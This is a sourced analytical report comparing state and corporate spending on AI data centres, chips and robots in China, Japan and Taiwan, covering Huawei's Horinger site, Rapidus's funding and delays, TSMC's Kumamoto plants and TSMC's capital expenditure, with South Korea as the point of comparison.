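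Bloomberg News' *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026), published on 9 June, described a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres. The plan was a draft in early discussions, and Bloomberg's sources warned that details could change. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres and connect them. The money would come mainly from central government bonds and state investment funds, with some bank loans and private capital.

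Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. It is unclear whether that means 80% of the chips or 80% of all spending on equipment. Under the second reading, a data centre could buy Chinese cooling, cables and servers and still use many foreign processors. The Tom's Hardware article *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* noted that limited domestic chip production could delay the network, which is supposed to be linked up by 2028.

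The sum was not entirely new. When officials issued guidelines for national data infrastructure in January 2025, they forecast about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years, according to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). Those guidelines covered data infrastructure in general, so they may not match the later plan exactly. Trivium, a research firm, called the amount, about $60 billion a year, "peanuts" beside American spending.

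China's leaders had adopted the network itself before Bloomberg's story appeared. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, approved in March, has a chapter on supplying computing power, algorithms and data, and a separate part on self-reliance in science and technology. The computing network is one of the "six networks" that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, wants to build, along with water, electricity, communications, underground pipes and logistics. CGTN (2026) reported that in May the NDRC promised detailed plans for all six soon.

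On 31 July an NDRC spokesperson, Jiang Yi, gave the forecast of 4 trillion yuan for computing networks and said that their development relies mainly on investment by companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). There are therefore three figures in use:

| Figure | Source | What it covers | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Bloomberg News, June 2026 | The state's data-centre network, over five years | Mainly the central government and state funds |
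| 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) | NDRC, July 2026 | All new direct investment in computing networks, 2026 to 2030 | Mainly companies |
| At least 5 trillion yuan (about $740 billion) | Bloomberg News, June 2026 | The 2 trillion yuan network, plus work to connect it to the power grid | Not stated |

Bloomberg's figure excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, so the 2 trillion yuan could be the state's half of the NDRC's 4 trillion. The two accounts of who pays are also easier to reconcile than they seem, because China Mobile and China Telecom are both companies and arms of the state. But the NDRC's figure is a forecast, not a budget. *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (Zhang, 2026) reported in June that NDRC spokespeople have stressed that market forces will be decisive.

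### What the internet companies spend

In 2025 Goldman Sachs forecast that China's top internet firms would invest more than $70 billion in 2026, or 15% to 20% of what the US hyperscalers would spend. The hyperscalers' spending has since risen, and $70 billion would now be about 10% of it.

Chinese spending may have risen well past the forecast too. Bloomberg News reported that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was considering up to $70 billion in capital expenditure alone. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, an average of about $19 billion a year at the mid-2026 exchange rate. Neither sum is a record of actual spending.

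A Chinese company may fall short of its spending plans even when it has the cash, because it can get too few AI chips. Tencent's capital expenditure fell by about 25% in the third quarter of 2025, to 13 billion yuan, and the company said chip supply would keep its spending that year below what it had expected. Microsoft also missed a spending forecast in 2026 because suppliers delivered late, but it could expect the equipment to arrive eventually.

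### How export controls shape the plan

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to all of China in October 2022 and has changed the rules many times since. The controls also cover many foreign products made with American technology. In December 2024 the United States extended them to HBM, which Samsung and SK Hynix had been selling to Chinese customers.

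The United States has loosened its rules on selling processors to China. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The permission did not cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are about one generation newer. Rules issued the next month required a licence for each sale and capped the volume at half of what American customers bought.

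By June 2026 Nvidia had still not shipped any H200s to China under the new policy. Bloomberg News took this as a sign that Beijing was becoming more confident about replacing some foreign chips with its own. In May a Chinese security agency approved nine types of domestic AI chip, making them easier to sell to sensitive industries.

Refusing the H200 would protect Huawei but deprive China of a lot of computing power. According to an article opposing the sales, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Beijing seems to have decided that buying them would weaken demand for Chinese chips just as their makers need customers. China also has good reason not to depend on a supplier whose government keeps changing the rules.

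Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period, offsetting much of Huawei's gain. Huawei depends on 5-to-7-nanometre-class manufacturing processes, while Nvidia can use TSMC's newest ones. Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

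Export controls are also part of the reason China wants a national network. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argued in DigiChina's *Forum* that the controls have pushed the government to get more work out of the chips it already has. If a data centre in one province is idle at night while another has a queue, a shared network can send the waiting work to the idle one. Such a network is less valuable to an American hyperscaler, which can buy more chips and already moves work between its own sites.

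### SMIC and CXMT

SMIC makes processors for Huawei and is the company China most needs for logic chips. It can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns. Instead it prints fine patterns in several passes on an older type of machine, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. SMIC can make advanced chips this way, but fewer of them and at a higher cost.

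In June the Big Fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). SMIC had issued about 40.6 billion yuan of new shares to buy the 49% of its Beijing subsidiary that it didn't already own, partly from the Big Fund. The fund exchanged its shares in the subsidiary for shares in SMIC, so the deal didn't pay for new machines. But the fund can sell the SMIC shares more easily, and could later invest the proceeds in other companies.

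CXMT, based in Hefei, is China's largest maker of DRAM. In December 2025 it applied to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4 billion) on the Shanghai stock exchange to upgrade its production lines and fund research. That is far less than the 400 trillion won ($261 billion) that SK Hynix alone has pledged for South Korea's southwest.

CXMT is still small in its market, with about 4% of world DRAM sales in the second quarter of 2025. It matters to South Korea for several reasons:

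- Price. Extra output from CXMT can lower the price of every DRAM chip that Samsung and SK Hynix sell, including those sold outside China.
- Endurance. CXMT lost more than 30 billion yuan between 2022 and 2024 and kept expanding. With support from the state, it may be able to keep building through a slump that would make a Korean company stop.
- HBM. Chinese AI chips need it, and the export controls keep Korean suppliers out. If CXMT learns to make good HBM for Huawei, it could later sell it elsewhere.

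South Korea has seen something similar in display screens. Hefei's government invested heavily in the screen maker BOE before it backed CXMT, and Chinese companies went on to overtake Korean ones in liquid-crystal displays. DRAM is harder to copy, and CXMT can't buy the most advanced machines. But Korean prosecutors think leaked Samsung DRAM technology has helped CXMT, and in December 2025 they charged ten people over the leak, including former Samsung employees.

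The controls help Samsung and SK Hynix by slowing CXMT, but the two companies also lose HBM sales, and CXMT gets a home market with little foreign competition. Both Korean companies own large memory fabs in China, and since the start of 2026 they have needed yearly American approval to bring equipment into them.

### What the money has produced

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI.

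Huawei doesn't publish the site's capacity, so Cottier and Bye estimated it from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building, since servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat that the cooling must remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of servers. Signs such as moving fans and water vapour suggested that three of the four were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also adjusted for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area, and estimated that 170 megawatts were in use.

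Cottier and Bye used sales records and the buildings' opening dates to estimate that the site had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. One 910C does about 76% as much computing as an Nvidia H100, so together the chips have about the same capacity as 81,000 H100s. The plausible range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

The national figures look similar to the comparison of two sites, which could have been misleading if China had many more of them. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, or around 60% of Colossus 2 alone. China's total capacity is larger because it also has older Huawei chips, other domestic chips and Nvidia chips that it bought before the rules tightened.

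Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger so far at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 for each H100's worth of computing. An Nvidia rack with 72 current processors does the work of about 180 H100s. The rack costs $3 million, or about $4.5 million including its share of the building, power and cooling, which works out to $25,000 per H100. China may therefore be paying around three times as much for the same computing power, despite its cheaper labour and construction. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's figures for Horinger rise almost exactly in step with electrical power, so they probably come from a standard price per megawatt rather than Huawei's bills.

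The gap may not close soon. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, when a building for Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips should open. That would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's present capacity.

The AI company DeepSeek runs its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950 and says the system already handles substantial customer traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, the system typically began answering 277 milliseconds after a request and then produced about 138 tokens (pieces of words) a second, which is fast enough for almost any use.

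The requests were very long, averaging about 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of that text. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in the state science newspaper 科技日报, puts the stored share at 97.2%, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request on average. The speed is due in large part to DeepSeek's software as well as to Huawei's hardware.

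DeepSeek's results also concern inference. Training a new model is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and a fault in one can hold up the rest. Still, inference is a large and growing part of AI computing. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a government institute, told the newspaper that moving inference to Chinese chips could free the better foreign chips for training. If he is right, Huawei can help China's AI companies considerably even before its chips match Nvidia's.

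Huawei is struggling to make enough chips. In September it postponed selling its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

### Failed projects and idle computers

China has wasted a lot of money on failed chip projects. The best-known failure is Hongxin, a company in Wuhan that planned to spend 128 billion yuan on advanced logic fabs. Its founders had little experience in making chips. It ran out of money without producing any chips commercially, and the local government took it over in 2020. Local officials had competed to attract chip projects and couldn't always judge them.

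Tsinghua Unigroup, a large state-backed chip group, borrowed heavily to buy companies and defaulted on its debts in 2020. In 2022 investigators detained several people connected with the Big Fund, including its former head, on suspicion of corruption.

But Unigroup had also started YMTC, which survived the bankruptcy and became China's leading maker of NAND memory. YMTC and CXMT are now both raising money from investors. The best argument for the Chinese approach is that the state paid for many projects, lost some of the money, and ended up with companies that can make memory at a large scale. It is harder to say whether that was worth the cost, since nobody knows what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. The waste makes little difference to Samsung and SK Hynix, because they have to compete with the companies that survived.

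Data centres have had a similar problem. Many local governments built their own, with different equipment and standards, which created what Guiyang Daily called "islands" of computing power. Cao Zhiguang, an executive at the company that runs a national computing hub in Zhengzhou, told the newspaper that less than half of the capacity in its network was in use before the hub began sharing out work, and that it now runs at full load. His company sells this service, so the claim about full load deserves some caution.

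Fast-growing demand should help fill the idle centres. Chinese AI models processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, over a thousand times as many as two years earlier. Some of the older centres may still be hard to use, because a large model needs many fast chips connected closely together, which small centres in different provinces can't provide. That would explain how China can have empty racks and a shortage of AI chips at the same time.

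### Humanoid robots

In robotics, China is well ahead of South Korea, and the South Korean government names China as its main rival. The market research firm Omdia estimated that companies worldwide shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Three Chinese firms, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech, accounted for more than 10,000 of them. South Korea's share of about 1% would be roughly 130 robots.

China aims to dominate AI under its five-year plan, according to Reuters' *China prepares $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. The NDRC treats robots as part of "embodied intelligence", which means much the same as Seoul's "physical AI". Its spokesperson discussed the industry alongside the six networks in May, Xu (2026) reported in *NDRC* for the People's Daily website.

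China's national venture fund can invest in robot makers, and cities including Beijing and Shenzhen have each set up robotics funds of about 10 billion yuan. Shanghai gave AgiBot free premises where workers guide robots through everyday tasks, such as folding clothes, to collect training data. State bodies' purchases of humanoid robots and related technology rose from 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million yuan (about $30 million) in 2024, which is still a very small market.

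South Korea's plan includes many of the same measures, including data factories and government purchases. China's advantage comes mostly from its suppliers. Its electric-car and drone industries already make motors, batteries and sensors in huge numbers, so a robot company can buy most of its parts nearby and test a new design quickly. Hyundai and Samsung also have experience with mass production, but the Korean government is still trying to get domestic firms to make many of the parts robots need.

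China's humanoid robot industry may be growing faster than demand. In November 2025 the NDRC warned of the risk of a bubble, saying that the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, many with very similar products. Many of the robots sold so far have gone to laboratories, schools and exhibitions, where they don't have to be cheaper than a worker.

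## Japan: subsidies to rebuild chipmaking

In November 2024 the Japanese government promised more than 10 trillion yen (about $63 billion at the mid-2026 rate of roughly 160 yen to the dollar) of public money for chips and AI by March 2031, the end of fiscal 2030. It hoped this would generate 50 trillion yen of public and private investment over ten years, of which it would pay about a fifth. Its share of some projects is larger. It has offered about a third of the cost of a memory-chip plant in Hiroshima, and it has supplied more than nine-tenths of the money raised so far by Rapidus, a new company that wants to make some of the world's most advanced logic chips.

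Japanese companies had about half of the world chip market in the 1980s and now have less than a tenth. Japan remained strong in chipmaking machines and materials, but its best logic fabs stopped at 40-nanometre chips, more than a decade behind TSMC. (A smaller number means a newer process, though it no longer measures any part of the chip.) The government wants annual sales of chips made in Japan to reach 15 trillion yen in 2030 and 40 trillion in 2040, up from about 5 trillion now.

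### What the 10 trillion yen consists of

Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act for Partially Amending the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing* divides the total into about 6 trillion yen of grants and research contracts and more than 4 trillion yen of financial support. The grants and contracts are worth about $38 billion, nearly as much as the $39 billion the CHIPS Act provided for factories in the much larger American economy.

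The financial support consists mainly of equity and guarantees. A state body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), can buy shares in a maker of advanced chips, give it buildings or machines, and guarantee its debts. A failure at Rapidus could therefore cost the state a great deal at once. The IPA can also guarantee loans to companies that buy large AI servers.

To pay for the early years, the government can sell special bonds and repay them from other public accounts, including one that holds state investments.

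Former prime minister Fumio Kishida had also set a goal of 10 trillion yen for chips, but his figure included private investment. The new 10 trillion yen is in addition to about 4 trillion yen that Japan had already earmarked, according to The Edge Singapore.

Between 2021 and June 2026, the government set aside about 7.2 trillion yen for chips and AI, Yokoyama and Nohara reported in *Japan unveils US$2.3 tril investment plan for next 14 years*. About 3 trillion of that was on top of the earlier 4 trillion, so the government had probably funded about a third of the new framework.

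Much of that came in the fiscal 2026 budget, which provides 1.239 trillion yen for AI and chips, up from 332.8 billion in the previous year's initial budget, according to the industry ministry's summary. It also provides a larger sum, 1.78 trillion yen in special bonds, to strengthen the state export insurer for Japan's $550 billion investment pledge to the United States.

### The Takaichi government's larger figure

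In June 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi presented a much bigger plan, which envisages more than 370 trillion yen ($2.3 trillion) of investment by March 2041. It covers 17 fields, and AI and chips account for 101.6 trillion yen of it. Japan's Cabinet Office's *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案） 参考資料* gives these amounts:

| Item | Expected investment | Period ends |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 68.0 trillion yen ($425 billion) | Fiscal 2040 |
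| AI for particular industries | 23.1 trillion yen ($144 billion) | Fiscal 2040 |
| Physical AI, mainly robots | 10.5 trillion yen ($66 billion) | Fiscal 2040 |
| Cloud services, data centres and batteries (outside the 101.6 trillion) | 32.7 trillion yen ($204 billion) | Fiscal 2035 |

The four items total about $840 billion, close to South Korea's $880 billion, but they cover a longer period and include software and batteries. The full 370 trillion yen is a poor measure of AI spending because it includes medicines, ships and anime, and more than twice as much for video games as for AI robots.

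Officials mostly based these sums on what large companies said they expected to invest. Where there were many companies or no firm plans, they extrapolated from market trends. The figures are therefore closer to forecasts than to budgets. The government expects to pay a little less than half of the 370 trillion yen, but The Star's *Takaichi unveils US$2.3 trillion spending plan* (2026) noted that Takaichi had not specified where the money would come from.

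The Cabinet Office also estimates that the 68 trillion yen for chips will produce 443 trillion yen of economic effects, or 6.5 yen for each yen invested. This figure is much less impressive than it looks because it includes both the new factories' sales and their suppliers' output. The value of a silicon wafer can therefore count once when the wafer maker sells it and again in the price of the chip. The figure also includes the further output that officials expect from higher household spending and company investment.

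The fiscal 2027 budget will show the government's intentions more clearly. The industry ministry has requested 4.53 trillion yen under a new category that has no preset ceiling. The increase over 2026 is smaller than it seems, because the category covers other industries as well as AI and chips. The request also includes spending that the ministry would normally seek in a supplementary budget, according to Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget*.

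Japan can't increase such spending indefinitely. Its public debt is about twice its yearly output, and the finance ministry has raised the interest rate it uses to estimate debt costs from 3% to 3.8% (Xinhua, *Japan's FY2027 budget requests hit record 915 bln USD*, 2026). In two of the government's three long-term scenarios, debt starts rising again relative to the economy in the 2030s.

### Rapidus

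Eight large companies, including Toyota, Sony, NTT and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022. It is building a foundry at Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, to make 2-nanometre chips using technology developed with IBM. Japan would go from making 40-nanometre chips to making the most advanced generation now in production, skipping the generations between.

The company hopes to win customers by delivering chips quickly. It plans to make and package them at Chitose. It also wants to process wafers individually rather than in large batches, so that engineers can find and correct faults sooner. Faster delivery could suit a small chip designer that needs a few thousand wafers quickly, but it won't help much if too many of the chips are faulty.

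#### Who has paid

The founders put up only 7.3 billion yen at the start. Nearly all the money since then has come from the state:

| Source | Amount up to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State research contracts | about 2.35 trillion yen | 85% |
| State equity, through the IPA | 250 billion yen | 9% |
| Private equity | about 175 billion yen | 6% |

The research money includes 631.5 billion yen approved in April, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026). The state also bought 100 billion yen of shares in February and 150 billion in June. The June purchase brought total equity to 424.95 billion yen, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). Reuters' $15 billion figure for state support matches the research contracts alone. With the shares, the total is about 2.6 trillion yen, or $16 billion.

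The state has therefore supplied about 59% of the equity, but after the February round it had only a little over a tenth of the votes. Most of its shares carry no vote unless it converts them, which it could do if the company got into trouble. It also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions such as a sale to a foreign buyer, but it leaves daily management to the company. The state's shares give taxpayers a claim on future profits, but most of their money went in as research funding, which earns no shares.

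Rapidus will need much more money. The industry ministry's plan of November 2025 put its total funding needs at over 7 trillion yen by fiscal 2031, including about 1 trillion from private shareholders and at least 2 trillion in bank loans. Private investors have so far contributed less than a fifth of their portion, and the banks will want state guarantees. If they get them, the public will still bear most of the risk on loans that the accounts show as private money.

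#### Progress and delay

Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025 and produced working 2-nanometre transistors that summer. A pilot line for packaging was in full operation by April 2026.

A working transistor is an early step. The company next has to combine transistors into cells of SRAM, the small, fast memory inside a processor. Each cell typically uses six transistors to store one bit. The company then has to make complete chips and, finally, get enough working ones from each wafer. If 30% of the chips on a wafer work, each good chip costs twice as much as it would if 60% worked.

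In November, AiSeek's *Rapidus risks missing its March 2028 mass-production target after SRAM setback* (2026) relayed reports that Rapidus had not yet made working SRAM cells, which its schedule called for by the summer. Rapidus said its research was confidential and repeated that mass production would begin in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028.

Three weeks later Rapidus postponed part of that production. A foundry gives its customers a process design kit, the set of rules and data they need to design a chip for its factory. Rapidus had planned to release a standard kit for uses such as cars and robots and a high-performance kit for AI data centres, both in fiscal 2026. The high-performance kit is late, so chips designed with it will go into mass production in fiscal 2028 at the earliest. The production date for standard chips has not changed.

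Rapidus said it delayed production because customers now want more from AI chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. The business daily Nikkei also found problems with production technology and slow improvement in the memory cells (SRAM), the Chinese newspaper Global Times reported in *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026). The SRAM trouble suggests that the process itself is behind schedule, though rising customer demands may also have contributed to the delay. TSMC has been making 2-nanometre chips for Apple in steady volume since the summer of 2026, so Rapidus will probably be at least two years behind it in high-performance chips.

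#### Will anyone buy the chips?

Rapidus had about 60 potential customers in July but no firm order for large volumes, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). In October the company named 17 partners, including the American software company Synopsys, that won't order chips themselves but will make ordering easier by helping customers with design.

The number of orders matters because most of a fab's costs are fixed. Rapidus plans to go from 6,000 to 25,000 wafers a month within about a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027*. If its buildings, machines and staff cost 600 billion yen a year, a figure invented for this example, the fixed cost per wafer would be 2 million yen ($12,500) at 25,000 wafers a month. At 6,000 a month, it would be 8.3 million yen ($52,000), far more than the $30,000 or so that TSMC reportedly charges for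 a finished 2-nanometre wafer.

The December delay makes that increase harder to achieve. Data-centre chips are the most obvious source of large orders for a 2-nanometre fab, while many car chips work well when made on older, cheaper processes.

半导体行业观察's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026), a Chinese version of a Reuters article, covers both sides of the argument well. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expects TSMC to keep about 80% of the market. But he thinks many of the remaining customers can't get enough capacity from TSMC, because their orders are small or it gives others priority. An executive at a possible Rapidus customer was more cautious. He feared that his company, which already uses TSMC, couldn't go back if it moved its orders to Rapidus and the project failed.

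Supporters also point to the risk of a conflict over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. A Japanese fab could keep some production going during a conflict, and local makers of machines and materials could test new products there. Secure supply is the best reason for public support, because the whole country would benefit and Rapidus couldn't charge for all of that benefit. But Japan would gain little security from a fab that can't make good chips reliably, and even Samsung has struggled to do that with chips this advanced.

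Accountability is also a problem. One Japanese official told Reuters that nobody would know for ten years whether Rapidus had succeeded, and that nobody could take responsibility. The company doesn't plan to sell shares to the public until around fiscal 2031. Until then, the most useful evidence of success will be large orders from customers that have no stake in Rapidus and receive no subsidy for choosing it. Rapidus seems likely to make some 2-nanometre chips by March 2028, but it looks far from running a profitable foundry.

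### TSMC in Kumamoto

Japan took less risk by paying TSMC to build a plant in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu. TSMC announced the project in October 2021, with Sony as a partner and customer. Toyota and the car-parts maker Denso later bought smaller stakes. The plant makes 12-to-28-nanometre logic chips, mainly for cameras, cars and industrial equipment. These chips were old technology for TSMC but much newer than anything Japan's own logic fabs could make.

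The state agreed to pay up to 476 billion yen towards the plant's $8.6 billion cost. When it approved the grant in June 2022, a dollar was worth about 134 yen, so the plant would cost 1.15 trillion yen and the grant would cover up to 41% of that. Because the cost was set in dollars and the grant in yen, the same grant would cover only 35% at 160 yen to the dollar.

| Plant | Planned cost | Maximum grant | Public share |
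|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Kumamoto, first plant | $8.6 billion | 476 billion yen | 41% |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second plant, plan of 2024 | $13.9 billion | 732 billion yen | 35% |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second plant, plan of February 2026 | about $17 billion | 732 billion yen, if unchanged | 27% |
| Micron Hiroshima, plant for HBM | 1.5 trillion yen | 500 billion yen | 33% |

These shares are far above Samsung's 12.8% grant in Texas, but the American tax credit could raise Samsung's total support to about 41%, the same as TSMC's at Kumamoto. Japan's support is simpler for the company because it doesn't depend on tax rules.

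#### Why Korean officials cite Kumamoto

Builders started work at Kumamoto in April 2022 and finished the building in about 20 months, working around the clock. Mass production began in December 2024, just over three years after the announcement. At Yongin, South Korea needed years to secure the land, which is why officials in Seoul cite Kumamoto as their model for speed.

South Korea can copy some of what Japan did. Japan's national government passed a subsidy law within months, and local officials worked on roads, water and permits during construction. The location is harder to copy, because TSMC had industrial land next to an existing Sony chip factory, while the Gwangju site is still an air base. The first Kumamoto plant also used a process that TSMC had run for years, and it cost less than a tenth as much as one of the planned Korean fabs.

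The second Kumamoto plant has gone much more slowly. TSMC had planned to begin construction by the end of 2024 but didn't start until October 2025. Its chief executive blamed local traffic, which the first plant had made worse. Demand for older types of chip was also weak. In February 2026 TSMC told Takaichi that it now wanted to make 3-nanometre chips there instead of the planned 6-to-7-nanometre generation. The change made the original production date of late 2027 hard to meet.

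The new plan would give Japan much better chips but also create a competitor for Rapidus. A Japanese company that doesn't need the newest process could order 3-nanometre chips domestically from TSMC, which has made them since 2022. The government would then be subsidising two foundries competing for some of the same customers. That may still be sensible if the main aim is security of supply, because a TSMC plant in Kumamoto would depend on engineers and decisions in Taiwan.

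### Micron in Hiroshima

Micron's Hiroshima factory once belonged to Elpida, the last large Japanese maker of DRAM. The government helped put 30 billion yen into Elpida in 2009, but the company went bankrupt in 2012 and taxpayers lost most of the money. Micron bought Elpida in 2013 and continued to develop new memory chips at Hiroshima.

Japan now subsidises the American owner, Micron. After smaller grants in 2022 and 2023, the industry ministry agreed in 2025 to pay up to 500 billion yen towards a 1.5 trillion yen expansion, and another 36 billion yen for research. Micron plans to make HBM there and start shipping it around 2028.

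Elpida's history shows that subsidizing chip factories is risky, but also that a factory and its engineers can outlast the company. Japan's grant to Micron matters to South Korea too, because Micron is the main rival of Samsung and SK Hynix outside China. The grant covers a third of the cost, which is much more generous than Korea's 20% tax credit on chip equipment, and Micron can collect it even in a year without profits.

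The industry association JEITA, in *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略* (2026), praised the government's recent chip policy as fast and well funded, after earlier efforts that people had mocked as slow and small. JEITA is not neutral, since its members receive some of the money. But TSMC built the first plant quickly, and Rapidus has at least reached the prototype stage.

### Data centres, AI models and robots

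AI software and data centres receive less public money than chips. About 387 billion yen of the fiscal 2026 budget goes to domestic AI models, data and physical AI, according to MEXC. That is a little under a third of the total for AI and chips, and about half of what Rapidus alone received in April and June.

Much of the support for AI models pays for computing. Since 2024 a ministry program called GENIAC has subsidised the processors that Japanese companies and universities rent to train models. The government's growth strategy, *日本成長戦略* (2026), concentrates on AI for particular industries, such as manufacturing and medicine, where Japanese companies have data that foreign developers can't easily get. The government doesn't expect to beat American companies at general chatbots. It also wants the domestic cloud market to grow from about 4 trillion yen to 30 trillion by 2035, which would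 require growth of more than 20% a year.

SoftBank is the largest private investor in this part of the plan. It bought much of a former Sharp screen factory in Sakai, near Osaka, to turn into a data centre of about 150 megawatts. It is building another at Tomakomai in Hokkaido that could grow to 300 megawatts, and the state agreed to pay up to 30 billion yen towards that site. Together the two data centres would have about a twentieth of the capacity in the first phase of South Korea's plan.

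SoftBank also develops its own Japanese language models and has a joint venture with OpenAI to sell AI services to Japanese companies. In December 2025, Japanese newspapers reported that SoftBank would invest 2 trillion yen ($12.5 billion) in domestic data centres over six years. They reported too that SoftBank and the AI company Preferred Networks would set up a business to build a large domestic model, with about 1 trillion yen of state support over five years. That business may be Noetra, a state-backed developer of AI models for robots, which has a similar purpose.

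Japan starts from a stronger position in robotics than South Korea. Its companies have about 70% of the world market for industrial robots, and they make many of the motors and gears that other robot makers need. Japanese companies have only a little over 10% of the much larger market for service robots, such as cleaning and delivery robots, according to the Cabinet Office's *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案）* (2026).

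The government wants more than 30% of the world market for AI robots by 2040, which it expects to be worth 20 trillion yen a year. It plans to collect training data from factories, develop a Japanese model for controlling robots, and have public bodies buy some of the first machines for jobs such as disaster response. South Korea's robot plan includes nearly the same measures. Japan has more experienced suppliers and, with its ageing workforce, a greater need for the robots. Neither country has yet shown that it can make general-purpose robots as cheaply as China.

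## Taiwan: TSMC's spending and the state's supporting role

Taiwan has announced nothing on the scale of South Korea's plan because one company, TSMC, already does most of the investing. TSMC makes more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. It expects capital expenditure of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and can pay for it from its own profits. The government's two main programs for chips and AI total about $2 billion a year. The government also helps with tax credits, land, water and power.

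### What TSMC spends

TSMC made a net profit of NT$763 billion (about $24 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 68.7% on a year earlier, and spent $13.84 billion on plants and machines (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Its operations brought in more than twice as much cash as it invested. By the end of September it had $126 billion in cash and securities, according to *台积电法说会* (Zhang Yaqi, 2026), a report on the company's October call with analysts. In the same quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, whose orders keep TSMC's fabs full, each spent more than their operations brought in.

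TSMC may not reach its spending forecast for the year. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so it would need to spend another $19 billion to $23 billion in the last quarter, at least 40% more than in the third.

TSMC has given no spending figure for 2027. It says only that its spending from 2026 to 2028 will be "significantly higher" than the roughly $101 billion it spent in the previous three years. It could meet that guidance without exceeding its 2026 rate, which would total $186 billion over three years. In October, analysts' forecasts for 2027 averaged $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. By November the average had risen to about $80 billion, according to 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*.

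The forecasts rose after TSMC's board approved another $40.9 billion of investment on 10 November. EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026) added up the year's four approvals. The total of about $146.6 billion is more than twice what TSMC will spend in 2026, because an approval lets managers order buildings and machines that the company may pay for over several years. An approval is a firmer commitment than a chairman's pledge, but it is not yet a contract.

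In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company raised its 2026 budget from an initial $52 billion to $56 billion mainly because of demand, but also because machines had become more expensive. Some of the increase will therefore not produce any more chips.

Samsung is spending nearly the same amount. Its 84.4 trillion won for 2026 is about $64 billion at the December exchange rate, including $58 billion for chips. At the weaker June rate, the chip part would be $50 billion.

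The Korean companies now earn much more than TSMC. TSMC's operating profit for the third quarter was about 36 trillion won, calculated from figures in Park Ji-eun's *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (2026). That is less than half of SK Hynix's operating profit and about a third of the Samsung chip division's. Wei told analysts he was "jealous" of the memory makers' margins, but said his customers could not survive if he raised prices four- or fivefold.

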